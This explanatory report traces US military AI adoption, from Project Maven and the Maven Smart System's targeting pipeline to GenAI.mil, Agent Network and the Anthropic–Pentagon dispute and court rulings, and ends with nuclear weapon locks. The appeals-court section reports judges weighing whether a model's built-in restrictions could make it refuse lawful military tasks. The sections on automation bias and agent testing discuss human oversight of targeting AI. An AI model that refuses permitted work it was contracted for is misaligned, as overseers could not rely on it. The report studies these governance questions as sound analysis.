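Like the NSA in the late 1990s, the American armed forces in the 2010s collected far more data than their analysts could examine. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock, and nobody watched the recordings. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from one commercial satellite company, Maxar.

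In April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a small team, which became known as Project Maven, to apply machine learning to this problem. To train a program for this, programmers show it thousands of images in which people have marked objects such as trucks, and the program adjusts itself until its markings match the human ones.

### A team outside the services

Work put the team under the Pentagon's intelligence office, so no armed service had to request it or give up money for it. He chose Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, to run it. Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that Cukor understood military operations and the technology, and had supervised people who write contracts. A copy of the encyclopedia article *Project Maven* puts the initial funding at $70 million, which came through special powers for rapid purchases.

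The team collected users' comments while it was still labelling images and building algorithms, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. The first tool marked people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and a mapping program called Minotaur then showed their exact positions. A week after combat trials began, the algorithm was correct about 80 percent of the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That figure does not distinguish missed vehicles, which may escape, from false labels on ordinary objects, which may lead to an attack on the wrong people.

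The tools also had trouble when conditions changed. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm became less accurate as the weather shifted. DARPA's robot vehicle had shown a similar weakness, but Maven's developers could improve their algorithm quickly because the soldiers who noticed the fault could talk to them directly.

Google supplied some of Maven's early image-recognition technology. It withdrew after employee protests in 2018, but the project continued because other companies were willing to do the work. One of them was Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching data. Palantir was suing the Army at the time, but it soon became Maven's main industrial partner.

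### The Army's own system and the Palantir lawsuit

The lawsuit concerned the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's official intelligence network. Analysts were supposed to use it to combine reports, drone video and intercepted signals. The Army had spent billions of dollars on it by the early 2010s, but many analysts in Afghanistan found it slow, unreliable and hard to learn. To trace a group that planted roadside bombs, they had to connect names, telephone numbers and earlier attacks, and Palantir's commercial program made this much easier.

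In July 2010, Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent an urgent request for better analytical tools. Several units asked for Palantir's software by name. Army headquarters refused or delayed many of these requests because it already had a program for the job, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). Some units still obtained the software through wartime offices that could buy equipment quickly. In 2012, the Pentagon's operational testers judged a new version of DCGS-A neither effective nor suitable. The Army removed the part that handled top-secret data and deployed the rest.

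The Army had reasons for its position. DCGS-A did more than Palantir's program, including receiving data directly from sensors, and officials worried about depending on one company's product. Palantir also sent engineers to help its users, while support for DCGS-A was poor, so soldiers' comparisons of the two programs partly reflected the difference in support.

In late 2015, the Army invited companies to develop the next version of DCGS-A. It wanted to pay a contractor to write new software, which excluded companies selling a finished product. Palantir sued in June 2016 under a 1994 law that requires agencies to consider commercial products first. That October, the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not properly examined whether such a product could meet its needs, and an appeals court agreed in September 2018. Neither court decided whose software was better. The Army had meanwhile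 allowed Palantir and Raytheon to compete for the work, and in March 2019 it chose Palantir, nearly nine years after Flynn's request.

### Scarlet Dragon

Maven got along much better with the Army. The Army first assigned it a military intelligence brigade as a partner, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fire weapons. He found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, which sends troops abroad at short notice. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to C4ISRNET, a defense news outlet.

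That year the corps began an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to Talk Technology (2025). In later rounds, soldiers practised finding a target, checking that it was lawful, assigning it to a unit and firing live rounds at it. Developers attended the exercises and produced a new version of the software about every 90 days. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer in charge, gave them goals instead of fixed requirements, and Kurilla judged them by how efficiently the corps could handle targets. At least 21 companies took part, and the contractor ECS Federal added and dropped companies as the work changed.

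The product was the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data, maps and requests to fire in one program. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is impressive evidence that the system saves labour, but the corps achieved the result in exercises, which cannot reproduce everything an enemy might do to hide or mislead.

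The system spread partly because its supporters changed jobs. When Kurilla took over Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, he introduced parts of Maven there. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to estimate roughly 80,000 users a year later. But nobody has published a count or shown how often these people use the system.

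On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, for fiscal year 2027. Maven took about as long to reach this point as Palantir took to win the DCGS-A work, but soldiers had been using and changing Maven's tools for most of that time.

### Explaining both cases

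Jon Lindsay's theory that users keep adapting software to their work fits both cases best. Analysts in Afghanistan and artillery officers in North Carolina both knew what the official tools lacked. Maven also had the central support that Lindsay recommended, while Palantir in Afghanistan was competing with a program that Army headquarters wanted to protect.

Posen's theory helps explain where Maven's support came from, since a civilian leader backed an unconventional officer. Rosen's theory fits less well because, although Kurilla was the kind of respected senior officer Rosen had in mind, nobody created a route to promotion for targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who led Maven in its early years, later called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people to fill its posts by 2017.

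Horowitz's two variables, cost and organizational change, do not explain why the two cases differ, because the Army could afford both products and neither required a new kind of unit. His 2018 forecast for AI was only partly right. Maven did begin with image analysis, but it then expanded into battle management, apparently without the resistance he predicted. This may be partly because the Smart System kept the Army's existing chain of approval, so commanders lost no authority to it.

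Courts have no role in any of these theories, although a lawsuit changed how the Army bought DCGS-A. Palantir could sue, unlike a group of dissatisfied sergeants, because a law on commercial products already existed and the company had the money for a long case.

### From a sensor image to a decision

Before the Smart System, officers moved information by hand between eight or nine programs, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Cukor has said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data. An attack on a newly discovered vehicle would go through roughly these steps:

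| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Direct sensors to the places they want to watch |
| Detection | Puts a yellow box and a label on a possible target | Confirm, correct or reject the label |
| Selection | Shows the target beside other information, such as the position of friendly forces | Decide whether it is valid and lawful, and how urgent it is |
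| Matching | Ranks the available weapons by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses the strike |
| Assessment | Displays new images and stores reports of the damage | Judge the result and decide whether to strike again |

People select and approve each target, so the Smart System supports decisions and is not itself an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. But Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers trust the machine too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Researchers could look for it by measuring how often reviewers reject the software's proposals and how long they take, but the published figures on Maven's speed include neither.

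Some targets come from existing lists rather than from a yellow box. Intelligence analysts spend years before a war compiling these lists of bases, radar stations and headquarters. Commanders can load these fixed targets into the same system, and the targets' accuracy then depends on old records as well as new images.

Palantir added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to Maven after the two companies announced a partnership in November 2024. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved Maven to other companies' models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

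Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes further, crediting Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference between ranking targets and suggesting them may matter less than it seems, because a commander with time to study only fifty entries will probably study the first fifty.

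### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figures on Maven count two different things, targets that staff processed and targets that American forces struck.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), cited by Steckler |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | The same official |
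| 5,000 a day | Targets processed after Claude was added | The same official |
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in Iran in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 | Targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days | A White House count of 8 April 2026, reported by Klare |

The three processing figures are weaker evidence than they look. CSIS gives the same ratios, a tenfold gain followed by a fivefold one, but takes them from an anonymous NGA official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who may also be the source of the three figures. The NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models, so its staff have an interest in the result. "Processed" could also mean anything from glancing at an image to completing a file that a commander can approve.

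American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, far fewer than the 5,000 they could supposedly process. Something other than processing speed must have limited the campaign by then, such as the supply of missiles and aircraft or the number of targets worth hitting.

None of the figures measures accuracy. If 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong, a staff that processes 100 targets a day will pass on about one error a day, and a staff that processes 5,000 will pass on about 50, unless its reviewers get better at finding them. They may well get worse, because they have less time for each target. Army leaders hope the Smart System will eventually support 1,000 decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

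A correct strike can also achieve nothing important. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defense targets, but destroying them was only a means to the war's political aims. Steckler argues that the bombing of Iran struggled to produce favourable results despite its scale, and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of attack flights was a notoriously poor measure of success.

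### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian officials have given higher totals, though the local prosecutor counted 156 in April.

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They told The New York Times in March that the preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still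 labelled the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used those data to set the strike's coordinates.

One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, according to Manson's reporting, as summarised by The Decoder. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Checking old entries is also slow. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there, according to InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of Manson's article.

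According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, other sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If they are right, the warning system worked but commanders overrode it.

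No official finding published so far attributes the strike to AI. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and officials told the Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Klare writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list", but the Times's account of the inquiry does not support that. The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target in Belgrade, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people.

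Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former officials also blamed human analysts. It suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. That is possible, and a program that compared target lists with public maps might have flagged the school. But it could not have used the analyst's note without access to the tool that contained it, and commanders could have ignored its warning too.

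The investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April. By early July, the command had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that DIA analysts almost always conduct after a notable strike. Cohen's sources saw this as an attempt to limit political damage, while a U.S. official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings that summer. On 20 October, nearly eight months after the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the investigation was still under way and that the Pentagon would release the results "when the time comes", according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

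## How are large language models and AI agents entering defense and intelligence use?

Far more Pentagon staff do office work than help choose targets, and most of the department's users first encountered large language models through tasks such as writing memos, ordering spare parts and preparing briefings. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, summarise documents and write code. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and by the following summer American officers were testing similar models on secret data.

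### From trials to a portal for everyone

The 18th Airborne Corps, which had developed Maven's targeting software in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, was an early user of large language models. In May 2023, Scale AI announced that the corps was using its language-model software on a classified network. That July, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran data exercises for the Pentagon, said that a model had taken ten minutes to answer a request for information that would normally take staff hours or days. In June 2024, the Air Force's research laboratory opened its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the unclassified network.

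The Pentagon then turned to the companies that made the leading models. In July 2025 it announced contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which the department was not required to spend. The companies were to help develop AI agents for national security missions, which the department did not specify. xAI received a contract even though its model, Grok, had just produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

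In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Leaders promoted the portal heavily, and *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an Uncle Sam-style poster in the Pentagon with the words "I want YOU to use AI".

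Other models took longer. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear on the portal in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Grok joined at the same time. Both had clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including routine tasks such as filling in travel forms.

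### How many people use it

Officials and journalists have published several figures for GenAI.mil's users, and they do not all count the same thing.

| When reported in 2026 | Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1.5 million | "Daily" users in one report, but total users in others |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Total users |
| 23 September | 1.7 million | Everyone who has used the portal |
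| 23 September | About 500,000 | People who use generative AI almost every day |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in a single week |

The word "daily" comes from *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) and is probably a mistake, since a later official estimate of near-daily users was only a third as high. The two September totals are also hard to reconcile. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have used an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in early July.

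The best available figure for regular use is Mazol's half a million people, or about one in six. It is rough, since he said they "seem to be" using generative AI pretty much every day. Even so, it is a large increase on the 80,000 or so people who, by his account, used generative AI in the department when the second Trump administration began in January 2025.

Some of this use is mandatory. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring a product into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, which is a reasonable aim, but employees who must use a tool will appear in the usage statistics whether or not it helps them. Officials have also encouraged the use of AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress relies on these reports to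 supervise the department, so an unnoticed error in one could do more harm than an error in a travel form.

### What users say the tools cannot do

Another official told Vincent that the department should not "oversell" its progress. This official pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no interface for other programs to call its models, and the official could not connect it to an email inbox or build agents with it. An employee who wanted the model to sort 200 unread messages would have to copy them into the chat window by hand.

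The complaint about agents seems to contradict a senior official's claim that the workforce had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 of them. The word may mean different things in the two statements. A saved set of instructions for a repeated task, such as turning notes into a standard memo, is easy to make and may count as an agent. A program that can read an inbox, look up a file and send a reply needs access that the portal did not provide. The count also doesn't show how many of the agents people used more than once.

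Computing power is another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the capacity to put AI into everything, and that the industry had the same problem. He wanted staff to match the size of the model to the job. Using a large model to draft a routine email takes up computing power that someone else might need for a harder task.

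### Classified networks and the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies started at about the same time as the armed services but have disclosed much less. In September 2023, the CIA office that collects public information announced a chatbot, called Osiris, for analysts across the intelligence community. By spring 2024, thousands of analysts were using it to summarise news and other unclassified material and to ask follow-up questions. The CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have original ideas but also makes things up. In 2025, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built another chatbot that imitates foreign leaders, so that analysts can practise predicting their responses.

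The NSA's director said in 2024 that more than 7,000 of its analysts were using generative AI tools, but he did not describe the tools in detail. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, said in 2025 that it had begun distributing some intelligence products produced without human help, with a label to warn readers. Neither agency has published evidence on whether AI makes its assessments more accurate.

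Commercial models reached the most secret networks through the kind of cloud service that the CIA first bought from Amazon. After 18 months of preparation, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for top-secret work in May 2024. The model could read files there but did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not appear in another user's answers. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service before analysts could use it widely.

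Claude also entered intelligence and defense agencies in 2024, and Anthropic later made versions called Claude Gov for national security users. By early 2026, Claude had become the department's main model for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has since called this reliance on a single model a mistake. Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which only named individuals may enter.

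### Agents for commanders, network defenders and secrecy officials

The Pentagon launched a more ambitious program, Agent Network, in June 2026. It covers battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Its agents are meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. If a missile launcher moved, for example, one agent might notice it in new images while others checked which aircraft were near and how much fuel they had. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports that the options are meant to arrive within seconds and that there are concerns about how the department will govern the agents.

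The department has promised rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network. But in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing test methods can support broad claims about such systems. There is no public evidence yet that commanders use Agent Network regularly.

Army Cyber Command plans to use AI agents to defend its networks. By October, it had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Mapping out the jobs is an early step, and people may still have to do most of them.

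On 5 October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in a more sensitive area, the classification of information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a plan to start a small deployment within six months, using an Air Force system called ACME. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, which establish for the first time that a fact, such as a radar's range, is secret. Other employees then apply each decision to every document that mentions the fact, so one mistake can spread widely.

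The existing process depends on hundreds of officials with outdated software, produces many errors, and has left a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thinks automation could help, since people already protect some information too much and some too little. But he warns that AI could misclassify information faster, and that an enemy might work out a secret by combining several releases that look harmless. The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which AI models it would use.

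Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity predicted this pattern, in which chat assistants spread quickly and widely while agents that change how a staff works take longer to come into regular use. The evidence on chat assistants supports the theory so far. It is too early to tell for agents, because most of the programs are less than a year old and either technical or organisational limits could explain the delay.

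### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil as well, but the negotiations led to the first public fight over who decides how a military may use a frontier model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account, and the two sides mostly accept the facts it sets out.

Anthropic already allowed national security customers to do more with Claude than ordinary customers, including analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. Its contracts still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had not treated these limits as a danger. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data, and awarded the company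 its July 2025 contract.

In the fall of 2025, officials told Anthropic that it must permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract in the department. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier it considers a security danger. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

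Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. American forces began striking Iran the following day, using a version of Maven that still included Claude.

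Both sides were arguing about uses that could be legal. For example, an agency can buy records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers. A model could combine millions of these records, more than a few analysts could ever study, into a profile of each person. Amodei wrote to Michael that lawmakers had not foreseen how much more surveillance AI would allow. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment but does not ban the weapons.

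Anthropic based its case partly on Claude's shortcomings. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the company knew how its models failed and was not second-guessing the department's operations. Anthropic also considered the restrictions on Claude's use essential to its founding purpose. It offered several times to help the department switch suppliers if they could not agree.

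For the department, the dispute was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold "any veto power", and that other vendors had not raised such concerns. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander relying on a model during a battle might find that the contract forbids the next step.

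This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the department was free to do so. It is weaker as evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its product, because the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had used two different laws.

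| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under challenge | A designation under a defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252), the President's order and the ban on contractors | A designation under a 2018 supply chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the department by 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no sound evidence of a risk | The department had enough evidence that continued use of Claude was a risk |
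| Latest known status | Still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending on 20 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and fair process. The department's justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to Claude on government systems. The government's lawyers later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. That left the claim that the department "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin thought the government had shown little real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and officials had kept negotiating with the company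 after blacklisting it.

The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

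Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the department in September. They held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Under her reading, a supplier that openly refuses a job differs from one that secretly damages its product. The majority was more concerned with whether the product would work when the military needed it.

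The majority's reasoning could affect other suppliers. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a forecast.

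### What other companies accepted

xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified networks in February 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the President's order against Anthropic and published parts of the text. The department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording in March. This ruled out the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans and required a further agreement before the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could use them. OpenAI also kept control of its own safety software.

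In April, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed in a classified contract to let its models be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly listed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as uses the models were not intended for, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

OpenAI's clause on surveillance came fairly close to what Anthropic wanted. Its clause on weapons was weaker, because it prohibited only what existing rules already prohibited. OpenAI said the contract locked in those rules as they stood in 2026, though critics doubted that the published wording did so. Because the government accepted these clauses, the dispute is harder to explain by the content of Anthropic's limits alone. Anthropic also claimed the right to decide what its limits meant and publicly criticized the department,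 and both probably mattered too.

Replacing Claude took longer than the department had ordered. On 6 March, its chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 10 September, eight days after that deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had led the department's side of the dispute, and he gave no test results.

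### Which steps became faster

The length of the journey from commercial product to government use depends heavily on where one starts counting.

| Technology | First public release | Government service | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's commercial cloud | 2006 | CIA cloud, summer 2014 | About 8 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft's top-secret cloud, May 2024 | 14 months |
| Gemini | December 2023 | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | 2 years |
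| ChatGPT | November 2022 | GenAI.mil, August 2026 | 3 years and 9 months |

The figures for Gemini and ChatGPT exaggerate the delay in one respect, because the companies had replaced the original models several times before the Pentagon made its versions available. Hegseth's January strategy set a much stricter target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release. ChatGPT reached the portal more than 13 months after the July 2025 contract, though later versions should be quicker to approve now that the service has clearance.

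Development has shortened more than any other step in adoption. SAGE, the air defense network of the 1950s, took eight and a half years from the first committee to the first working centre, and the intelligence system SAFE took about eight years from planning to first use. Their builders had to design much of the technology themselves. The Pentagon bought language models that already worked and that many of its employees had tried at home. It could also spread them quickly, since anyone with a computer on the right network could open the GenAI.mil portal. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users after six months, while SAFE had about 3,200 four years after its first version.

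Security approval is still slow. ChatGPT missed its planned date by about two months, and Anthropic waited 18 months for its clearance. Connecting a model to email, databases and planning software also remains slow, because each connection exposes more data and needs its own permission. These connections largely determine whether an agent can do more than chat.

Negotiating permitted uses has become an extra step in adoption. IBM did not ask the Air Force to promise how it would use SAGE's computers, and an agency that paid for its own software could usually decide what to do with it. With frontier models, the agency and the developer may have to settle questions about surveillance and weapons in the contract because Congress has not answered them, and a disagreement can remove a model from service after thousands of people have come to depend on it.

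## When was safety review built into military computing, and why?

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude through a contract, and the Pentagon replaced the model. Earlier limits on military computing came mostly from people inside the government who could withhold a weapon, a rating or an approval. American officials built such checks into nuclear weapons from the 1960s, into computer security and weapons testing in the 1980s, and into autonomous weapons in 2012.

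### Locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured European bases where allied forces stood ready to use American nuclear weapons, which by law had to stay in American possession. At a German airfield, they found armed bombs on a plane with a German pilot in the cockpit, guarded by an 18-year-old American with a carbine. They asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without American permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist travelling with the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

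NATO's supreme commander had decided that January to keep complete weapons on allied planes and missiles, and nobody had told the committee. Some missiles needed two keys, one held by an American and one by an allied officer. American custody therefore "hung by the thin thread" of a single key, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The committee accused the department of not complying with the law. It recommended that every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

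The report reached John F. Kennedy soon after he became president in 1961. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO Europe until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The armed services wanted those weapons in Europe, so they had a reason to accept the locks.

In May 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described four things a lock might do, each harder than the last:

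- stop a single psychotic person from firing a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent American or allied troops from firing without orders during a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force

Wiesner thought the available equipment would help a good deal against individuals and disobedient troops. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, which would need a way to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that opened only after receiving a preset number. Some bombs would have a simpler combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to explode. The Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for front-line troops, was too difficult to include.

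The cheapest plan, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The largest, at about $23 million, covered every nuclear weapon committed to NATO, including those on American aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose this plan in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The money was to come from an additional appropriation for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the warheads, so the services did not have to give up aircraft or missiles to pay for it.

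Commanders would still bear the risk of delay. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that locks were useful in some places but opposed putting them on weapons entirely in American hands. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device introduced in a hurry. If an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops might have working weapons they could not fire. The fear was reasonable because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

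Wiesner's memo had partly answered this objection. Any level of command could hold the codes, and in an emergency a headquarters could release them to the American officer beside the weapon, who would then be as ready to act as if there were no lock. The delay therefore depended less on the lock than on the rules about who held the codes.

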